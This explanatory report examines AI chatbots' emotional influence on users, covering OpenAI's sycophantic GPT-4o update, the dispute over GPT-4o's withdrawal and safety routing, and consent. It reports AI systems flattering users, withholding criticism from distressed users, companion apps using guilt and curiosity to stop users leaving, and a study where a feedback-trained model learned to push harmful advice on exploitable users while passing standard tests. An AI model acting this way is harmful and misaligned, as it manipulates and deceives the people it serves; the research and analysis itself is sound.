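OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before a conversation. It began restoring the previous version on the 28th, which took about a day.

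OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In terms of the formula, OpenAI had changed r. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish experiments separating the effects of the changes, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

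OpenAI did not intend the flattery, but some of its expert testers had warned that the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. It went ahead because of those users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call". Users' approval had thus misled the company twice, first as a training signal and then as evidence that the training had worked.

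To its credit, OpenAI reversed the update within days and published an unflattering account of what had happened. It also promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, and to announce even subtle changes, since it had not announced this one properly because it expected few people to notice.

Five months before the update, researchers had already shown that training on thumbs-up ratings could produce worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to do things such as take drugs, and it learned to do so. When only 2% of the simulated users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise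 and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change.

The researchers also had the trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, but the result shows that training can lead a model to cite users' wellbeing to justify behaviour it learned only because users rewarded it.

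This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The model was small, another language model played the users, and the researchers deliberately made some of those users exploitable. The experiment showed what training on ratings could do under those conditions, but it didn't measure how often this happens in products.

### Written guidelines and warmth without selfhood

Developers also describe in writing the character they want a model to have, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. A guideline can affect a model through training, if the developer rewards replies that follow it, or through the system prompt. OpenAI uses both methods.

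In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, separates whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems to users. She thinks science cannot settle the first question without clear tests, but that developers have a good deal of influence over the second through the examples they reinforce, the tone they prefer and the boundaries they set. A company could deliberately train a model to seem conscious, but she says OpenAI would not want to release such a model.

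Jang calls the aim "warmth without selfhood". ChatGPT's default personality should be "warm, thoughtful, and helpful without seeking to form emotional bonds". It should not have an invented past, romantic interests or a fear of death, because she thinks these would invite unhealthy dependence and confusion. But it may say "I'm doing well" when someone asks how it is, since reminding users at every greeting that it has no feelings would be tiresome. A chatbot that followed these guidelines would not tell the woman in the leaving example that it would be hurt if she went to bed.

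The guidelines limit what the model says about itself, but they don't prevent attachment. Jang expects users' bonds with chatbots to deepen, and notes that even people certain that AI is not conscious can become deeply attached to it. She writes that steady, non-judgmental attention can feel like companionship to someone lonely. OpenAI's design therefore removes one source of attachment, the belief that the chatbot has feelings, but keeps the attention that can also cause it.

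It is unclear how much harm a chatbot's apparent inner life does. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) found that people who saw companion chatbots as more conscious and humanlike tended to report greater benefits to their social lives. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy a chatbot's company may come to see more of a mind in it. Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt that an apparent inner life is generally bad for users.

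Some users who are attached to ChatGPT reject the aim itself. One, who signed her reply to Jang as Starling, wrote that users like her are not confused and that they create meaning together with the chatbot. She argued that OpenAI should trust the chatbot's interactions if it is capable of meaningful ones, and should let the mathematics run if it is only mathematics. The second half of this argument fails because OpenAI's choices shape every version of ChatGPT, and the personality Starling values is a product of training. Her claim that she is not confused is stronger, and nothing in Jang's essay refutes it.

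Models do not always follow their developers' guidelines. Jang admits that ChatGPT apologises more often than OpenAI intended, and that it often flatly denies being conscious, although under the Model Spec it should discuss the uncertainty. One user described the opposite problem in a thread about the essay on OpenAI's forum, also called *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*. They wrote that ChatGPT had rejected the name they gave it and wanted to choose its own. This is a single anecdote, but it describes the kind of selfhood that the guidelines were meant to exclude.

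### Memory and human-like cues

Developers decide whether a chatbot stores information about its users, what it keeps and when the model sees it. For example, the system might store a note about a user's hospital appointment, or keep the earlier conversation, and supply it to the model along with her message the next day. When the chatbot then asks how the appointment went, it can seem to have been thinking about it, and the user may feel that someone knows her.

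Developers choose many of these cues deliberately. Jang says OpenAI uses words like "think" and "remember" because they help less technical people understand the product. She also says ChatGPT feels different from a car with a name partly because it recalls what a user said and mirrors their tone. Commercial motives may matter too. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered* describes a leaked strategy paper in which the company treats human interaction as a long-term competitor to AI. A company could hold that view and still sincerely want to avoid encouraging dependence, but the two will sometimes conflict.

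Memory can also change how honest a chatbot is. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested how a model responds when it has information about how the user has been feeling, in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. They used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and 400 from a forum for unpopular opinions. Each of seven models first assessed the post as a third person's story or opinion, then received the same post as a message from the user. Another model, whose labels agreed well with those of human annotators, classified the judgments in the replies.

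In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone who had been cruel to him at college, kept quiet about it, and pushed the jury to convict. When assessing the juror as a third person, a model called this highly unethical. When the user was the juror, its response was only that it might have been better to disclose the connection. When the model had information that the user had been feeling sad, it described his satisfaction as understandable.

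Across the first set of posts, the models dropped between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of their critical judgments when they addressed the user directly, and rarely added new ones. The study's design may explain part of this gap. The researchers asked for an evaluation in the first condition but gave no instruction in the second, where a user telling a story may not have been asking for a judgment.

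The effect of emotion is easier to interpret because the models addressed the user in both conditions and only the information about the user's feelings changed. The researchers added a line to the system prompt saying that the user had recently been in one of seven emotional states, roughly as a memory feature might. The share of critical judgments that the models withheld rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed most, by 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion. Claude changed little in response to the system prompt, but by 16 points when users said they were distressed.

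With the unpopular opinions, the models seldom switched from disagreement to agreement. More often they stopped taking a position, which Li and colleagues call evasive sycophancy. GPT-4o's rate of doing this rose by 63 points when the user was angry, although that figure comes from only about 38 posts that it had originally disagreed with.

These were single replies to Reddit posts, from models released in 2024 and 2025, and the study did not measure whether anyone was worse off. A considerate friend might also put off criticising someone who is lonely, but the friend can bring it up the next week, when a chatbot that remembers the loneliness may still hold back. Probably no developer wanted its model to be less candid with lonely people. The effect probably comes from training models to be supportive in general, and memory gives it more chances to appear.

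### Messages that keep users in the app

The audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues provides the clearest evidence of emotional influence that serves a company's interests. The share of goodbyes that drew a manipulative reply was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The researchers sorted these replies into six tactics, then tested five of them, along with a kind goodbye, in their experiment with the chatbot Jessie.

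| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average stay after the goodbye | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will harm it | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer or explanation | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
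| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Acts as if the user may not leave | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ordinary kind goodbye | Wishes the user well | Not applicable | 16 seconds | 0.23 |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

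Curiosity explained the success of the fear-of-missing-out message, in which the chatbot said it wanted to say "one more thing" before the user left. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. After all five tactics, anger helped explain why people wrote more but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that they objected and then left. In a sample of people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. When the chatbot "grabbed" one person by the arm, they asked whether it was threatening them.

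Guilt explained none of the effects, but it may matter more to people who have long been attached to a chatbot. The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions. Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the curiosity message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, but it did not test guilt.

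The most engaged users may also be the most exposed to these tactics. In real conversations from two chatbot services and in an earlier study's data, 11.5% to 23.2% included a goodbye. The share was above half among some of the longest conversations.

The differences between apps give only partial clues about whether companies wrote these messages, rewarded them in training or failed to notice them. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, so all three gain from longer sessions, but Chai had the lowest rate of the five. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, so some of the clinginess may come from the characters rather than the underlying model. That explanation fits Replika less well, because it presents a single companion as its own product.

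Companies may not lose customers over the most effective tactic, the curiosity message. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye and 43 after the curiosity message, but 70 after the plea that the chatbot needed the user and 74 after the attempt at restraint. In a 2026 summary of the work, De Freitas and colleagues add that curiosity does less to keep people in the chat when they sense an intent to manipulate them. But "one more thing" sounds like something a friend might say, so many users will have no reason to suspect manipulation.

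## The dispute over GPT-4o, 2025 to 2026

Many GPT-4o users complained about losing the model, whereas users of companion apps may resent a chatbot that tries to stop them from leaving. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, brought it back for paying users, sometimes replaced it with another model mid-conversation, and then removed it again. Parts of the dispute resemble the distancing example, except that OpenAI announced most of what it did.

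### Replacement and return, August 2025

According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from its release in May 2024 until 7 August 2025. That day, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that there was no transition period. If a user opened an old conversation with GPT-4o, GPT-5 continued it. Wu reports that during the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

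Users protested at once, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon replied on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and "watch usage" to decide how long to support it. Free users did not get it back.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical uses, and 6% did both. Nearly three in five posts fitted none of the study's ten categories. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

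Lai also searched the posts for language about losing a choice. Users' rights or their say in decisions came up in 27.7% of the posts with such language, compared with 14.9% of the others. Grief and betrayal showed no clear pattern of this kind. Lai concludes that the removal of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. That is plausible, but the data cannot establish it, because complaining of being forced to switch is already close to claiming a right to choose. The posts also came from only 381 accounts.

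### Safety routing, September 2025

OpenAI gave its safety reasons later that month in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises. The company wrote that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. It also wrote that GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, but gave no figure for this. It admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken over a long conversation.

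This led to safety routing, the practice of automatically passing a sensitive or emotional message to a different model from the one the user chose. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced it on 2 September. For example, when the system detected signs of "acute distress", a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking would answer. Reasoning models work through a problem before they reply, and OpenAI said they followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests.

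In late September, users of GPT-4o noticed that other models were sometimes answering them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI had begun testing a system that routed individual messages to different models, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Each switch was temporary. If a woman using GPT-4o wrote about her divorce, GPT-5 or a reasoning model might answer, and GPT-4o might then answer her next message, about a recipe. She could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT. Turley compared the system with the way ChatGPT already passed difficult problems to a reasoning model.

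At the start of the month, OpenAI had described acute distress, which is an emergency. Turley's phrase, "sensitive and emotional topics", is broader and covers much of what people tell a companion.

Some users ran their own tests to find out what caused a switch between models. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) describes one such test, based on 48 exchanges with GPT-5. Technical data attached to the replies showed that a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety" had written some of them. The model Lex had chosen answered a request to "distil" its last reply, but the safety model answered when Lex wrote "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", using a name for the chatbot's persona. Affectionate remarks and questions about the persona also led to switches.

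Lex considers the evidence irrefutable, but one user's test of a single pair of messages cannot show what caused the switch. The second request added praise and a name, and the earlier conversation may also have had an effect. The test also involved GPT-5, not GPT-4o. The Decoder reported that other users had found similar results, which makes it likely that OpenAI's system did switch models for some harmless messages.

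Lex infers that OpenAI was policing relationships with the chatbot, but even a system designed only for emergencies would catch many harmless messages, because emergencies are rare. If one emotional message in 1,000 shows acute distress, and the system catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it would switch about 51 of every 1,000 messages. Only about one of those would come from someone in acute distress. OpenAI might reasonably accept 50 needless switches to get a better answer to one person in danger, but the other 50 people might reasonably mind, especially since nothing on the screen told them.

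OpenAI had announced the policy, but a user had to suspect a particular switch before she could ask about it. This is a red flag under the disclosure test, though a weaker one than in the distancing example, where the developer tells the man nothing.

In November 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI wanted to protect its users as well as itself, but called routing a "dominated" strategy, meaning that OpenAI had options that were better in every way. He argued that it could let people opt in to GPT-4o, perhaps with a warning, and openly end a conversation when it had to step in, or it could announce a date and withdraw the model altogether. He objected to OpenAI taking away the experience people wanted while pretending that it had not.

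Mowshowitz is right about the secrecy, but neither of his alternatives is better in every respect. A person in crisis might well opt in, and ending her conversation could be worse for her than switching her to a more careful model. Withdrawing GPT-4o would also take it away from people who used it safely. The simplest improvement would have been to label each switched reply. A label might feel like a rebuff to someone in distress, but so might an unexplained change of tone.

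OpenAI has since developed "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant facts from an earlier conversation into a later one. OpenAI says they are for use only in rare, high-risk situations.

### The withdrawal of February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It acknowledged that some users preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth", and said it had used their feedback to improve the personality of newer models and add controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used, but it did not give safety as a reason.

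The figure of 0.1% is hard to interpret. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that it could mean about 100,000 people. The petition *Save GPT-4o* objects that automatic switching had lowered the number. Free users also could not select GPT-4o, so the share among people who had the choice must have been higher. If one user in twenty paid, and only they could choose it, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice, which is still a small minority.

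Legal pressure may also have contributed to the withdrawal. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, presents the withdrawal as a response to eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The lawsuits gave OpenAI a motive, but the company has not said that they influenced its decision.

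The protest continued with a vigil on 28 February, when some thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by 量子位, a Chinese technology site known in English as QbitAI. In May the #Keep4o Community (2026) asked OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying users or sell access to it as an extra. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let others run it, or at least a promise not to delete them. By October the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and according to 量子位, OpenAI had not responded to the campaign's demands.

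Programmers could still reach versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the service that connects other software to its models, and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes users who tried to build replacements this way. But Wu notes that OpenAI never offered a permanent API version of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users had known. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave notice on 14 October that it would remove GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027. As of early December 2026, developers have about six weeks left with it.

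### Whether newer models are less empathetic

Many protesters said GPT-4o's successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim by comparing GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-5-mini, the smallest of the GPT-5 generation. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, each with ten messages from a user, such as someone grieving, a lonely retiree or a person who tried to start a romance with the chatbot. Each model went through every conversation five times, which produced 2,100 replies, and an automated judge scored them from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

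| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.115). The newer models were better at recognising a crisis and somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice. The largest safety gap was in a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early in that conversation, and the model missed the crisis in two of the five runs, while GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. But when a user was having panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-4o scored 9.68.

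These results support OpenAI's claim that its newer models handle emergencies better, but they are much weaker evidence against users' complaints. A language model scored the responses on a platform that belongs to the first author's company, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, so the scale may have been too coarse to separate them. The models also had no history with the user and followed the same short instructions, whereas ChatGPT users were comparing a familiar companion with its replacement. For most paying users, that replacement was not GPT-5-mini.

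A more fundamental problem is that the judge gave marks for recognising and validating feelings, which a reply can do without the humour, rhythm or familiarity that someone misses. OpenAI accepted that users preferred GPT-4o's warmth and changed later models in response.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o seemed more empathetic because it was less consistent and users remembered its best moments. This is speculation, since nobody asked users what they remembered. GPT-4o's empathy scores also varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and less than o4-mini's.

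### Two readings of OpenAI's conduct

The reading more favourable to OpenAI is that the company corrected a product that had fostered harmful attachment. The sycophantic update of April 2025 was to GPT-4o, and bereaved families were blaming the model for deaths. Its successors seem to recognise crises better. OpenAI also listened to its users by restoring GPT-4o within days, keeping it for another six months and making the newer models warmer. Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI could easily have made GPT-4o safe without changing it in other ways, because he thinks people valued the same traits that made it unsafe.

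This reading does not easily explain why OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o to paying users for six more months if the model was too dangerous to keep. Routing may have made it safe enough, but then safety does not explain why OpenAI withdrew it.

The critics argue that OpenAI encouraged users to become attached to GPT-4o, then removed the model without giving them a say and called this safety. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024 with a voice that laughed at jokes, and Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day of the announcement. The Decoder similarly argues that OpenAI created the problem itself by designing ChatGPT to behave like an empathetic partner.

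This evidence shows that OpenAI wanted a chatbot that seemed human and that people would enjoy, but not that it wanted anyone to depend on it. The accusation that OpenAI justified the removal as "safety" fits routing, which OpenAI defended on safety grounds, better than the final withdrawal, which it explained by low use and better successors. Users had no formal part in any of the decisions, although OpenAI reversed the first one after they protested.

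Both readings can be largely true. OpenAI may be right about GPT-4o's faults and still be responsible for having released it and for how it treated its users. The evidence favours OpenAI on how well its newer models recognise emergencies, and the critics on the sudden removal in August 2025 and the unmarked switches that followed. Neither side has good evidence about whether attachment to GPT-4o harmed most of the people who felt it, because the lawsuits describe the worst outcomes and the campaign's testimonials describe the best.

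### Loss, notice and being treated as unwell

GPT-4o's supporters complained that they had lost the model, that OpenAI had given too little notice, and that the company treated them as unwell. A user can have good grounds for one of these complaints and not another, though people often treat them as one.

Wu's study gives a rough idea of how common each complaint was. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and March 2026, and classified them using GPT-4o mini. Among the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, the most common was for OpenAI to explain its decisions and answer for them (46%). Users also wanted GPT-4o kept or restored (42%), opposed routing and other changes to the model's behaviour (21%), objected to the stigmatising of users or their relationships with AI (13%), and asked for a fairer transition, including reasonable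 notice and adequate replacements (12%).

These shares describe the campaign, not GPT-4o's users in general. Wu had so far compared the software's classifications with a human's for users' reasons but not for their demands. In May 2026, before Wu's paper appeared, the campaign cited an analysis of exactly 61,846 posts, which suggests that the study and the campaign shared data.

The complaint about loss would remain even if OpenAI had given a year's notice and treated everyone with respect. A friendlier GPT-5 may satisfy someone who liked GPT-4o's tone, but not someone who believes Rui exists only in GPT-4o. OpenAI can reply that old models take money and attention to run, and no company can promise to keep a product forever. That is a fair answer to a demand for permanent service, but a weaker one to the request that OpenAI at least preserve the model, because its competitor Anthropic has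 promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

The complaint about notice, which concerns how OpenAI carried out its decision, is the easiest to check. After the first protest, Altman promised "plenty of notice" of any future withdrawal, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). In November 2025, VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that OpenAI had set no date for removing it from ChatGPT. The users' page *Why Keep4o / Timeline* mentions a December email saying that GPT-4o would stay on the web, but only the users' account supports this. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* give the withdrawal dates for developers and organisations.

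| Who lost access | Notice given | Access ended | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| Developers using the ChatGPT version through the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| ChatGPT users, final withdrawal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Business and education customers with custom chatbots | 29 January 2026 | 3 April 2026 | 64 days |
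| Developers using the remaining API versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

Ordinary ChatGPT users, who probably included most of the people attached to GPT-4o, had the shortest notice both times. OpenAI could say that Altman had warned them in August that the model's future depended on how many people used it, but he did not say when it might go. Fifteen days did at least give people time to say goodbye, which one user in Lai's study had regretted being unable to do. But it is a short time to rebuild a way of working or find other support, and hard to describe as plenty of notice. OpenAI did not suggest that GPT-4o was dangerous enough to require a quick withdrawal. Developers have a similar but smaller complaint: their latest notice was about half the six months that OpenAI promises in its own policy.

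The complaint about being treated as unwell concerns respect. In a February 2026 press release, the #keep4o community rejected words such as "addiction" and "delusion" for support that some neurodivergent people rely on. It cited a survey in which 47% of users said that their therapists saw GPT-4o as a positive aid. This is weak evidence of a benefit, since it comes from a campaign's survey and relies on users' accounts of their therapists' views. But users can object to strangers calling them deluded without first proving that a chatbot is good for them. Some of the hostility came from inside OpenAI. Wu records that a member of its technical staff posted in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it "dies soon".

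OpenAI's official language was more careful. Its January announcement described the preference for GPT-4o as a matter of style and creative work, promised fewer "preachy" replies and spoke of treating adults like adults. Routing is harder to defend against the complaint that OpenAI treats affection as a symptom. A user who writes something affectionate and gets a reply from a model meant for sensitive moments may reasonably feel judged in this way, even though checking everyone's messages for signs of distress does not amount to diagnosing anyone. Restoring GPT-4o did not settle this complaint, because paying users already had the model back when routing began.

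## What users have consented to

In the forum thread *Emotional Harm Through AI*, a ChatGPT user complained that OpenAI had changed the model's emotional tone without users' consent after they had formed a relationship with it. GPT-4o's supporters have made similar complaints. A company can reply that everyone with an account accepted its terms of service. The strength of that reply depends on what consent requires and how much a person can know when she signs up about how a chatbot will later affect her feelings.

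### The conditions of valid consent

Consent can make it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong a person. A surgeon who operates on a patient with her agreement is treating her. Without it he is normally assaulting her, even if the operation goes well. Medical and research ethics generally ask for five things:

- *Disclosure.* The other party has told her what it will do, why, and what could go wrong.
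- *Understanding.* She has grasped what it told her.
- *Voluntariness.* Nobody forced or manipulated her into agreeing.
- *Specificity.* She agreed to this particular thing, and not just to something loosely related to it.
- *Withdrawal.* She can change her mind later without a penalty.

She must also be capable of making the decision, which is in doubt for young children and for some people in crisis.

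Some emotional influence doesn't need consent, such as a friend cheering you up or a chatbot answering a sad message kindly. Consent matters when people would otherwise have good reason to object to the influence, for example because it is hidden or exploits a weakness. Companies can point to three things that look like consent, but they meet the conditions for consent to very different degrees.

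| Condition | Accepting the terms of service | Seeing a notice that the chatbot is an AI | Choosing a "warm" personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Weak. Anything relevant is somewhere in a long document. | Covers what she is talking to, but not how it may influence her. | Good for tone, if the label is accurate. |
| Understanding | Poor. Few people read the terms. | Good, for that one fact. | Fairly good. She can try the setting and see. |
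| Voluntariness | Partial. She must accept everything or go without. | Does not arise, because nobody asks her to agree to anything. | Good, if the other settings work equally well. |
| Specificity | Poor. One click covers everything. | None. | Good for warmth, but not for what the company does with it. |
| Withdrawal | She can leave, but may lose a chatbot she has known for a year. | Does not arise. | Easy. She can switch back. |

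Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot meet this duty with a statement that appears only in its terms and conditions. A clause that is not enough to inform users that they are talking to a machine can hardly be enough to obtain their consent to subtler influence on their feelings.

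The European Commission considers one prominent notice sufficient in most cases, but expects that companion apps and conversations with distressed users will probably need periodic reminders. More reminders would make it harder for users to forget that the chatbot is software, but would not turn the notice into a form of consent. The woman in the leaving example could see "You are talking to an AI" every ten minutes without ever having agreed to let the chatbot plead with her at bedtime.

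Choosing a personality setting comes closest to real consent, but only to what the setting describes. A user who chose "affectionate" has no reason to complain about endearments, but she can still object if her companion makes her feel guilty for logging off. The company could offer a separate setting that lets the companion beg users to stay. Anyone who turned it on would have much less reason to complain, and the number who did would give some indication of how many users want this behavior.

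### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

The best-known dispute over consent to emotional influence online concerns an experiment that Facebook ran from 11 to 18 January 2012. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the experiment, which tested whether people's emotions spread to their friends through text alone. The researchers changed what 689,003 users saw in the News Feed, where Facebook shows a selection of friends' posts.

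Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Facebook left some of their friends' positive posts out of one set of users' feeds, and some of the negative posts out of another set's. Each time a user viewed their feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user, but it stayed visible on the friend's own page. For control groups, Facebook left out a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

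| What Facebook reduced | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Friends' positive posts | Down 0.1 percentage points | Up 0.04 points |
| Friends' negative posts | Up 0.06 points | Down 0.07 points |

These effects are tiny. The largest is about one fewer positive word per thousand. Cohen's d, which measures a difference against the ordinary variation between people, ranged from 0.001 to 0.02, and researchers commonly call even 0.2 small. Kramer and colleagues replied that an effect of 0.001 would still have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. The experiment also measured people's words rather than their feelings, and someone whose friends sound gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact without feeling any worse.

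Nobody told the users about the experiment. The paper defended this in one sentence, saying that all users accept Facebook's data use policy before opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". After publication, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most research under US federal rules. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow those rules. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked or studied, had decided that its review of human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Verma did not retract the paper, but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of consent and opting out.

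Facebook always filtered the News Feed and constantly tested new ways of doing so, which means users never had an unfiltered feed to lose. That is a better defence than the one in the paper, but a user who accepts that Facebook will pick the posts most likely to interest her has not agreed that it may hide her friends' good news to see whether she becomes gloomier. The policy was not specific enough to cover the experiment, and users could not withdraw because they didn't know it was happening.

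The small effects reduce the harm, but they do not make up for the lack of consent. A doctor who slips a harmless pill into a patient's tea to see what happens has still experimented on her without asking. The published averages, though tiny, also cannot rule out a larger effect on a few people.

Chatbot companies face the same question whenever they test a new personality on some of their users, as OpenAI did before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Their influence is also more direct than Facebook's, because their own models write what users read, whereas Facebook chose among posts written by people's friends.

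### Why consent is harder to give to a chatbot

Unlike an operation that a patient consents to, a chatbot's influence has no set date or description. Someone may sign up for help with job applications in January and be discussing her marriage with the same chatbot by June, after two changes of model. In January she accepted only a writing tool. It is hard to say when the company should have asked for her consent again, because she came to confide in the chatbot gradually.

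By the time a chatbot asks a user for consent, it may have already affected the judgment she would use to answer. If a doctor gave a patient a drug that made people more trusting and asked for consent an hour later, the patient's "yes" would mean little. A chatbot's influence is much weaker, and people often change their minds about chatbots. But a user who has spent six months with a chatbot that agrees with her is not in the best position to judge whether so much agreement is good for her. A further question is whether preferences that the chatbot helped to form are still her own.

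Consent also requires disclosure, and some influence works less well once people know about it. This is no loss for the curiosity messages on companion apps, since people are unlikely to consent to a tactic that fails when they understand it. But disclosure can also weaken benign influence. A chatbot might help someone stop brooding by changing the subject to her garden, and explaining why would probably spoil the effect.

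Medicine deals with this by asking for consent to the method in advance instead of to each use of it. People who join a drug trial agree that they may receive a placebo, without learning whether they have. Similarly, the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* do not count software that teaches a language by subliminal means as manipulative if it operates transparently and users freely choose it. The chatbot's user could agree beforehand that it may sometimes steer her away from brooding. The developer in the distancing example could have asked the man for the same kind of consent. If it did not ask because it expected him to refuse, it had a reason to think he did not consent.

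### When pressure and dependence look like consent

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on chatbots that present themselves as caring, argues that a user's agreement may show very little about whether a decision is her own. A person's control over her decisions can weaken in two ways. A chatbot may influence her without her noticing, for instance by presenting one option as the caring one and gently repeating it. Or she may gradually hand over her judgment, until she no longer works out her own reasons or talks to people who might disagree.

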